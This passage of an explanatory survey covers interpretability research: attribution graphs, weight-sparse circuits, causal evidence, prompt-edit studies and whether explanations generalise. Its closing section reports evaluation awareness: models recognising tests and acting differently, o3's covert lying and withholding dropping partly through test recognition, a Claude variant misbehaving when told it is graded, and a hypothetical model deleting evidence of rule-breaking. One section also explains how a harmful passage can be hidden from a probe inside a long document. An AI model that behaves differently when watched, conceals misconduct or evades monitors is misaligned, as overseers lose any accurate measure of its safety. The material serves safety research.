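To check this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. Making this change at the line break made the model likely to end on "green", but making it at other words had no effect. This is good evidence against the idea that a strong push towards "green" would have produced the word wherever it was applied.

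Activating features for a word can make the model end a line with that word, even when this breaks the rhyme. When the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote a line ending in "night". With the "green" feature active, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

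It is less clear how often the model plans without such help. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the replacement model may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though it says this is hard to quantify. The published cases come from that quarter. They show that certain mechanisms exist in the model, but are a poor guide to how much of its behaviour anyone could explain this way.

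### Replications on smaller models

Other groups have since built their own versions, including the open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, and users of the website Neuronpedia have generated more than 7,000 graphs. In a joint review, researchers from five organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) report that the replications reproduced many of the original findings on small open models, though with some missing pieces and some components nobody could interpret.

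Goodfire, one of those organisations, tried the method on a task where researchers already knew a circuit, meaning the set of connected parts that produces a behaviour. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses GPT-2 Small, a model that can continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The method found sensible features, such as one that is active for years ending in a number close to 11 and suppresses anything lower. It also found one that favours even answers when the input is odd, which has no obvious use here. According to the joint review, the overall account differs somewhat from the earlier one, mainly because many features respond only to a narrow range of years.

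### Models with fewer connections

Attribution graphs are complicated partly because each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of the connections during training instead of trying to disentangle them afterwards. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

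The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, freezing every other part of the model at its average activation. A circuit counted as doing the task if it gave the right answer a typical probability of about 86 percent. The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code about as well.

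One task was to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early neuron is active for any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it selects the matching mark. The circuit still does the task when everything else is frozen, and the rest of the model does it badly when only the circuit is frozen.

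Few circuits in an ordinary language model are this easy to follow, and the researchers used the circuit for closing nested lists to predict a mistake the model would make. But they chose three apparently simple tasks to interpret by hand and spent about a day on each. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of these small models remain uninterpreted.

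The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models. They therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with a layer-by-layer translation between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the wrong mark. A second attempt on a different task had a weaker effect.

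*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models one at a time. They could not do the same for Pythia-70m, an ordinary model used for comparison. The finding makes sparse training look more promising but also suggests that such explanations will not transfer easily to the models people use.

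### Which claims an experiment supports

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Association asks whether two things occur together, intervention asks whether changing one changes the other, and a counterfactual asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these levels to interpretability and argue that evidence from one level cannot establish a claim at a higher one. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

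| Evidence | Level | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at one layer predict whether the model refuses | Association | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer makes the model refuse |
| Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervention | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work against new jailbreaks |
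| For one harmful request that the model granted, a particular change would have produced a refusal | Counterfactual | This change would have prevented that answer | The same change would work on other requests |

Probes and sparse autoencoders provide evidence at the first level. Ablation, steering and patching provide evidence at the second level when researchers average the effect over a set of prompts. The causal claims in an attribution graph are about the replacement model, and they remain hypotheses about the original model until someone intervenes on the original.

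At the third level, a researcher can rerun the same prompt through a neural network with one activation changed, and so find out what that exact change would have done. Nobody can do the equivalent with a patient, who can't be given a different treatment on the same day. Questions in ordinary terms are harder to answer, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. Many different changes to the activations might count as "recognising" it, and they need not all lead to the same answer. The researcher also has to decide what stays fixed. If she removes one part and lets later parts react, they may compensate. If she freezes the later parts, she learns the removed part's direct effect but not what the model would really have done.

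Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. In a typical case, researchers describe "the circuit" for a behaviour after a patching experiment has found only one place where a change affects it. The count depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable results.

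### More than one circuit can fit

That wording matters because several circuits can produce the same behaviour. A successful patch doesn't rule out the others, as in the example where two parts could each supply "Paris". Joshi and colleagues recommend patching in both directions, but even this cannot show that no other route exists.

The tools can also introduce differences of their own. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, used a toy model with known workings to study the type of replacement that Anthropic used. The replacement turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts. This can happen because training penalises active features, and a shortcut can need fewer of them than a chain does. The replacement's outputs were still correct, so comparing outputs would not have exposed the problem. The post found only preliminary signs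 of this in real language models.

Ameisen and colleagues themselves saw something similar in a model completing an analogy between capitals and countries. A replacement model with separate features for each layer contained a long series in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. A replacement model with features that contribute to many layers compressed this series, which made the graph easier to read but lost the interaction.

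Addition is a harder case. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Other researchers found that models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral on which addition works somewhat like turning the hands of a clock. The joint review warns that replacement models can "shatter" such shapes into separate features. Both accounts might describe the same computation, much as an equation and a long list of points can describe the same circle, but the list would not show how to handle a point it leaves out.

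Intervening on a model can sometimes settle whether it really uses a particular step. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers Austin, and the graph shows both a path through Texas and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, which it should not have done if it relied only on the direct path. This is evidence for the step through Texas, but it doesn't show that the model uses no other route. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they investigated, so a correct explanation may need to name several.

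A circuit may be specific to one network or shared by a whole family of them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for more research on how training shapes models, point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single moment in its training. Sparse autoencoders that start from different random numbers can learn different features from the same model. But they also cite Tigges and others (2024), who found that high-level mechanisms were consistent across model sizes and stages of training. A broad description, such as "the model finds the opening mark and copies its type", is therefore more likely to apply to other models than a list of neurons is.

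### What the error terms hide

The largest replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22 percent. The graph represents this missing part as error terms, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. In one representative graph for the smaller 18-layer model, researchers could trace about 61 percent of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt and the rest to error terms.

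The gaps tend to be larger on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalisation. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace how it had recognised the request. The replacement model had been trained on little text like this. An explanation would be especially useful for such prompts, which attackers often use because a model's developers are less likely to have prepared for them.

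The graphs also do not show why attention moves information from one word to another. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph traced the answer to features marking option B but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. The joint review mentions a newer version of the method that accounts for attention, though nobody had yet reproduced it on open models.

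An advantage of this method is that readers can see its gaps. If a graph consists mostly of error terms, they know not to trust it, whereas a plausible written explanation gives no such sign. A partial graph can also be right about the part it covers. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in their graphs with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the real model, and found a correlation of 0.72. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers, so claims about a short stretch of a graph are more reliable than claims about a long chain.

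### Changes that never happen naturally

An intervention can also mislead by putting the model into a state that no real input would produce. In the earlier tiny network, which subtracts age from age plus blood pressure, a patient aged 60 with a blood pressure of 120 gives neuron values of 60 and 180 and an output of 120. Changing a real patient's age would change both neurons and leave the output at 120. But setting only the age neuron to zero raises the output to 180, which might lead a researcher to conclude that the network takes age into account. Setting it to an average age of 50 has the same problem, because the output still changes, to 130.

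Researchers working on large models often make changes of this kind. Features in Anthropic's replacement models are never negative in normal use, but in many experiments the researchers suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym when the prompt asked for an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their natural strength, which they call unnatural. The results can also be odd. In the 36 + 59 problem, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, which might suggest that it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91.

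The intervention may need to be strong because the features capture only part of a concept. If the error terms carry some of the signal for "opposite", turning off the features leaves that part in place, and the intervention may have to outweigh it. The researchers can also check how specific the effect is. Random damage to a model would be unlikely to produce a grammatical line of verse that ends in a chosen word, or to do so only when applied at the line break.

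Patching partly avoids the problem because the copied activation comes from a real prompt, although its combination with the rest of the altered run may still be new. In the tiny network, copying only the age neuron from another patient creates the same mismatch as ablation, while copying both neurons from a patient with the same blood pressure correctly leaves the output at 120. Gao and colleagues accept that freezing parts at their averages is an imperfect test of their circuits and say that full confidence would require a form of causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap activations between inputs that their explanation treats as equivalent and check that the behaviour stays the same. For the quotation-mark circuit, they could swap the "double mark" signal between two unrelated lines of code that both open with a double mark. If the model then closed either line with a single mark, the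 explanation would be incomplete.

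## Whether explanations hold in new conditions

Researchers build an explanation of a model from the inputs they examine, but people mostly need it for inputs that nobody has examined. Two explanations can agree on every examined input and disagree on others. Suppose explanations A and B both imply exactly what the researchers observed. The observations are then equally probable under either one, and Bayes' rule gives

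P(A | observations) / P(B | observations) = P(A) / P(B)

Because A and B agree on the inputs tested, the study doesn't change how likely A is relative to B. Testing a thousand more inputs wouldn't change this either if A and B also agree on those. The researchers may still prefer A because it is simpler, but they had that reason before the study.

The example of two diseases with identical early case counts showed that training data can fail to determine which rule a model learns. Here the model has already learned its rule, but the researchers cannot tell which one. They can test whether it is rule A or rule B by running the model on an input for which the two rules give different outputs, but only if someone has thought of B.

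### "Doctor" or "male"

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The English sentence gives no gender, but Spanish requires one, and the model writes "El doctor", which is masculine. A reviewer wants to know whether it assumed a man because the person is a doctor, which would be a bias. She finds a neuron that decides whether the model writes "el". In the toy data she is using, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and the neuron fires for exactly these people. It could therefore be detecting doctors or detecting men:

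| Person in the sentence | Appears in the data | If the neuron means "doctor" | If it means "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Yes | Fires | Fires |
| Female nurse | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| Female doctor | No | Fires | Silent |
| Male nurse | No | Silent | Fires |

Two other rules fit the data. The neuron might require the person to be both a doctor and male, or either one might be enough. In general, if k kinds of input are missing from the data, 2ᵏ yes-or-no rules fit the data.

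To choose between the two explanations, she has to vary the input, because they disagree about what makes the neuron fire. She can try "The doctor lost her stethoscope" and then a sentence about a male nurse, and the two results together single out one of the four rules. Intervening on the neuron does not help her choose. If she sets it to zero in a sentence about a male doctor and "el" changes to "la", she has confirmed that the neuron controls the article, which both explanations already implied.

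Even then, she has only eliminated the rules she listed. Suppose the neuron fires for male nurses but not for female doctors, which fits the rule "male". Spanish also uses the masculine as its default, so the neuron might fire whenever the sentence does not mention a woman. The table has no example that separates these two explanations. She would need a sentence such as "The nurse lost a stethoscope", which does not give the nurse's gender.

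Lee and colleagues also describe a real dispute of this kind. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. Researchers found that popular datasets contained clues that let a model do well after reading only one of the sentences, which gave reason to suspect that models had learned this shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger showed in 2022 that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily rely on it, so a model could score highly with or without the shortcut.

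### Explaining odd answers by editing the prompt

Researchers can judge an explanation without knowing the true cause by testing whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the input were changed. They call this counterfactual simulatability. Most tests of it have used hints that the researchers planted, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". Planted hints make the cause easy to check, but they cover only one kind of cause.

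Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted behaviours that nobody had planted. They built a system called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, which works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30 percent of the time. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question that decides whether an answer shows the behaviour.
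3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and collects 30 new answers after each edit. A separate model applies the same yes-or-no question to every answer, so the rates are comparable.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's open model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 to max − 1, then adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer gave the range as 2 to 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, it appeared in only 1 of 30.

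When the parameters were renamed "upper" and "lower", Gemma made the error about 57 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for "multiplier" and "offset". Replacing either "max" or "min" alone removed most of the errors. The rest of the script made no difference, since Gemma got the range wrong about 93 percent of the time when it saw only the function. Adding a comment that explained what the two parameters did only reduced the error rate to 73 percent. Gemma was probably relying on names that suggest a range instead of following the arithmetic.

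The edits can also produce evidence against a model's own explanation. When a small reasoning model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first in the list, and after the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit, because many of the agent's explanations are probably incomplete. An investigation costs one or two dollars, so a developer can often afford to run one to find out why a model gave a strange answer.

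### Three tools that gave no help

Karvonen and colleagues then used the measured effects to test interpretability tools. They turned the experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, counted it as false if the change was 15 points or less, and dropped the claims in between. The false claims were plausible, because the investigating agent had thought each edit worth trying.

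A second AI agent read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It did this once with the conversation alone and once with up to five uses of a tool that reads activations (an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder). The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the agent rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

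| Predicting agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two tools made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions noticeably worse. The tools also did not help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when the researchers allowed more uses of each tool. The researchers then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting each tool's instructions and settings, but this did not help either.

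The agents did pay attention to the tools. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel that the user had not named, and it filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. Because the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning famous streamers, and xQc is one, the agent concluded that changing the default would make no difference and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32. Changing the default actually stopped the behaviour. In another case, the descriptions showed that Gemma associated a snippet of code with one fixed explanation whatever surrounded it, and the agent corrected a wrong prediction.

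The tools most likely failed overall because they described the prompt feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. Among 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only three. Weaker hints were common, but the agent could usually get the same information by reading the conversation. When the descriptions didn't mention a cause, the agent tended to decide there wasn't one. With this tool, the agent's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones.

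### How much the failure matters

The agents could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let them edit the prompt, because that would have given them the answer, or use steering or patching, which come close to doing the same. The result therefore does not apply to the methods that provide causal evidence about a model's internals. The best possible score on these claims is also unknown, since some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

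The test also only approximates the situations in which people want these tools. Anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and count the answers. Interpretability would be more valuable where no simple edit isolates the cause, such as when a model may have behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. CHIVE selects behaviours whose cause is in the prompt, where an agent reading the conversation can see it, so reading the conversation alone is an unusually strong baseline. But if a tool cannot identify the cause of a behaviour when researchers can check the answer, they have less reason to trust it when they can't.

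The same kinds of tools have helped in experiments where researchers trained a model to hide something. A hidden word, for example, may show up in the activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator only has to notice that it does not belong. The cause of the randomNum error was visible in the prompt, but it was difficult to pick out from everything else there.

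Some researchers recommend using these tools to suggest explanations that people can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues also doubt this use, at least for explaining a single odd behaviour. They took the four main cases from the paper on natural-language autoencoders, including the one in which Claude answered English messages in Russian, and described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. Claude Opus 4.1 included the published cause of the Russian replies among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guesses easier. A tool could still be useful for scanning thousands of conversations for something strange.

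### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they used the experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and then trained it on the measured yes-or-no answer. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

The training carried over to a task it had not included. The researchers gave the models posts in which people ask whether they have behaved badly, with the user's opinion added. They then asked whether removing that opinion would change the model's verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B said yes every time. Afterwards, it said yes in 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 percent of those where it had not. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same conversations, said yes in 67 and 12 percent of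 these cases, respectively.

The results were weaker on exam questions that contained a planted hint. Qwen3-8B flagged 83 percent of the hints that had mattered, but also 53 percent of those that had not. The larger model erred in the opposite direction on users' opinions, flagging only 11 percent of those that had changed its verdict. Still, on conversations held out from training, including many from a different source, both models ranked the claims about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did.

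To test whether the models had learned to examine themselves, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the examples about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on the examples about Llama-3.1-8B. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. So the models had probably learned general patterns of how a given model behaves, which another model can learn too. Belinda Li and others had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in a narrower test with planted hints, and nobody has explained the difference.

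Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. These explanations helped weaker models predict the effect of an edit but misled stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. A developer could use a self-trained model to forecast its own behaviour with little effort, but should trust its answers only about as much as those of a good outside observer.

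### Checking whether the model still uses the same method

Interpretability has done better when researchers already knew how a model solves a task and checked whether it was still using that method. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answer would be correct after a change that should not matter, such as a different language or a typing error. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

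One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier research had shown that the model first works out whether the answer is the first or the second name and then looks up that name. Huang and colleagues located the part of the activations that holds this position. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then checks a new sentence as follows:

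1. Run the model on the new sentence and save the part of its activations that holds the position. For Mary, this should be "first".
2. Copy that part into a run on a familiar sentence that the model completes correctly, for example one that begins with Anna and Tom.
3. Check whether the model now answers with the first name, Anna.
4. Repeat with k familiar sentences and calculate

score = (number of runs that give the expected name) / k

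If the score is close to 1, the model has computed a position it can use in the normal way, so its original answer is probably right. A low score means the new sentence has disrupted the method, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with an ordinary probe trained on the model's last token to tell right answers from wrong ones. For questions about whether an item's price falls within a given range, the probe scored 0.955 under familiar conditions, on the same scale as in the table above. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, its score dropped to 0.627. Counterfactual simulation started lower, at 0.907, but fell only to 0.856. On the task with names, rewording the sentences lowered the probe's score from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than chance.

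Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes tested. An ordinary probe can use any pattern that happens to accompany right answers, and many of these patterns disappear when conditions change. A signal that the model's right answers depend on is less likely to disappear. But causal importance was not enough by itself. Some signals in the early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted little about whether it was right, probably because the model computed them correctly even when it later made a mistake.

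The method is less useful where researchers know little about how the model works. On multiple-choice questions covering dozens of school and university subjects, they knew only how the model turns a chosen option into a letter. The model's own confidence was a slightly better guide on these questions under familiar conditions (0.810 versus 0.785). Counterfactual simulation also requires running the model on the new input, so it can help users spot a doubtful answer but cannot help developers identify in advance which inputs will cause trouble.

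### Two rules for brackets

Predicting a model's behaviour from familiar inputs alone is harder. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, attempted it with 270 small models that judged whether a string of brackets was valid. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The models could learn either of two rules:

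counting rule: o(n) = c(n)

nesting rule: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "()))" satisfies neither. The string "())(" has equal numbers of each bracket, but its first three symbols close more brackets than they open, so it satisfies only the counting rule. Li and colleagues left all strings that satisfy only the counting rule out of the training data. Every model reached at least 99 percent accuracy on the kinds of strings it had trained on, whichever rule it had learned.

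When the researchers tested the models on the strings they had left out, most followed one of the two rules. A small group instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These models cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of strings they had seen. Someone who studied these models on familiar strings could have correctly described how they worked there and still been wrong about what they would do on the new ones.

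Even so, the models' attention on familiar data gave a useful sign of how they would handle new data. In some models, an attention head singled out the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. The researchers found a similar sign in 79 models that turned statements into questions. Given "The dog that can bark will run", a model that has learned to move the main verb's auxiliary produces "Will the dog that can bark run?", while one that has learned to move the first auxiliary starts the question with "Can". Models that attended to the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences usually handled the unfamiliar ones correctly.

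Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns in the bracket models, which should have made the models worse at the nesting rule if the heads were carrying it out. Models with one type of head did get worse, but models with the other, far more common type got better, so those heads had been interfering with the rule. They could still help predict whether a model had learned the rule, even though they didn't cause it to follow the rule.

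The two studies addressed different questions, although their findings seem to conflict. Huang and colleagues, who found causal signals the most reliable, wanted to know whether one model would get a particular answer right. Li and colleagues compared hundreds of models to see which traces of training were associated with which rule. A company with one large model does not have hundreds of models to compare, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be difficult to apply to larger models.

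In the same experiment, disabling the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on new ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models, at 0.24. Other parts of a model may compensate for a disabled part on familiar inputs but not on new ones, so an ablation that changes nothing on familiar inputs is weak evidence that the disabled part is unimportant on new ones.

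### Detectors that stop working

Features from sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kissane and others in which a feature associated with refusing harmful requests did not carry over between chat conversations and ordinary web text, even though the language model was the same. If the text used to train an autoencoder rarely prompts the model to refuse, training puts little pressure on the autoencoder to keep a separate feature for refusal.

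A detector can also fail when its inputs become longer, even if it reads each word as well as before. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe checks every token and raises an alarm if any one of them looks harmful, and that it wrongly flags one harmless token in 100,000. If its mistakes are independent, it will raise a false alarm for about 0.5 percent of 500-token messages. For documents of 100,000 tokens, the figure is

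1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Averaging the scores avoids this but makes a short harmful passage harder to detect in a long input. If a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 0.9 on each token and every other token scores 0.1, the average is 0.5 for a 100-token message but only 0.104 for a 10,000-token one. An attacker could therefore hide the passage in a long document. If developers know how long inputs will be in use, they can reduce both problems by training and testing probes on inputs of similar length.

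### How far explanations have carried over

So far, explanations have held up best when they describe the overall method a model uses for a narrow task. Huang and colleagues could follow such a method through changes of currency, language and wording, and Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar strings. Descriptions of individual parts are less dependable. In the bracket models, a quarter of the heads of the more common type attended to the opposite set of brackets when given the new strings. Probes trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones sometimes failed after a change as small as a new currency sign.

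These changes were all mild, and the researchers always knew what a correct answer would be. None of the studies tested, for example, whether an explanation of why a model is honest in routine work would still hold when the model could gain by lying. Li and colleagues compare their goal to the tolerances of a well-understood instrument, which specify the conditions under which it may fail. An explanation of a language model would be much more useful if researchers could say when it may fail, but at present they can usually list only the conditions they have tried.

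The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition announced by Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, tests such predictions on harder problems and stronger models. Participants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will get most of the changed versions wrong. Mathematicians have written each problem as a template with a program that calculates the answer, so the organisers can change the side lengths of a triangle, for example, and still know the correct answer. They planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for the final test, with at least eight models.

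The organisers' first attempts show how difficult this is. On a sample of the data, an ordinary probe was right 58 percent of the time (±7.5 points), where guessing would be right half the time. A classifier that used signs of the model's uncertainty during reasoning was right 69 percent of the time (±10 points). Participants may use weights and activations, but also token probabilities and other statistics that don't require access to the model's internals. A team could therefore win by measuring the model's uncertainty, without finding out how the model solves anything. Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final results for 1 December 2026.

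## Tests that the system recognises as tests

If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, the test is itself a change of conditions. The model may then behave one way while developers are checking it and another way for its users, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal the difference. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with that model in September 2025, notes that crash tests for cars don't have this complication. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. It may appear explicitly in the model's output or only in its activations.

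### From noticing a test to acting on it

A developer might give a model an invented office job in which emails show that the model has broken company rules, and it has a chance to delete the evidence. The model may notice that the emails read like fiction, whether or not it mentions this in its written reasoning. It may then guess that the developer wants to measure honesty and leave the evidence alone for that reason, although it would have deleted the files in a real company.

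Only this change of behaviour makes the result misleading. A model that spots every test but would act identically in a real office gets an accurate score. To see what the error depends on, let q be the share of test runs in which a model takes the situation for a test, and r the share of real uses in which it mistakenly does so. Let a be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and b its rate when it does not. If nothing else differs between the test and real use, then

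rate in test − rate in use = (q − r)(a − b)

If a model suspects a test in 80 percent of test runs (q) and 10 percent of real uses (r), and misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test (a) and 5 percent when it does not (b), it misbehaves in 1.8 percent of test runs but 4.6 percent of real uses. If we swap a and b, the figures are 4.2 percent in the test and 1.4 percent in use, so the test makes the model look worse than it is. The error disappears if the suspicion does not affect behaviour (a = b) or if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings (q = r). Igor Ivanov, who designs safety tests meant to be hard to recognise, therefore thinks it acceptable for models to suspect a test during ordinary use, as long as they cannot tell tests from ordinary use.

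Most people worry that a model will look too safe in tests it recognises. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes evidence for this from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to follow rules against covert actions such as lying or withholding information, and the rate of such actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent. The training also made the model explicitly mention tests more often in its reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model recognised that it was being tested.

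A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test. In August 2026, Qi and others at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, to see what faulty tasks do to a model. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave in such cases by adding a notice that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. A test with these cues would overstate how often this model misbehaves in ordinary conversations. The failure would still matter, because any user can tell the model that its answer will be graded.

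### Noticing without saying so

In an early study, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognise tests. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, and asked nine models which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, where two human reviewers were almost perfect. Scores were lower on ordinary chats, at 0.71 to 0.77 for the best models and 0.81 for the reviewers.

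The models could often work out a test's purpose too. Without being told that a transcript came from a test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the test's purpose 84 percent of the time when choosing from a list, and nearly half the time when answering in its own words. Giveaways included odd formatting and made-up web pages. These results show what a model can work out when asked, and some models used the question itself as a clue. All the models also mistook too many real conversations for tests.

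A model can recognise tests without mentioning them. In findings included in Anthropic's system card, AISI counted how often models raised the possibility of a test without prompting. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. But when AISI asked the models to distinguish tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as the earlier models. Training alone can make models mention testing more often. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, reports that the rate of awareness rose from 2 percent early in one long OpenAI training run to 20.6 percent late in the run.

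A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is poor evidence that it has not noticed. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* studied a model that adds more type hints (notes on the kind of data a variable holds) to its code when it recognises an evaluation. Instructing the model to answer without reasoning first almost completely stopped it from mentioning the evaluation, but it still added some extra type hints.

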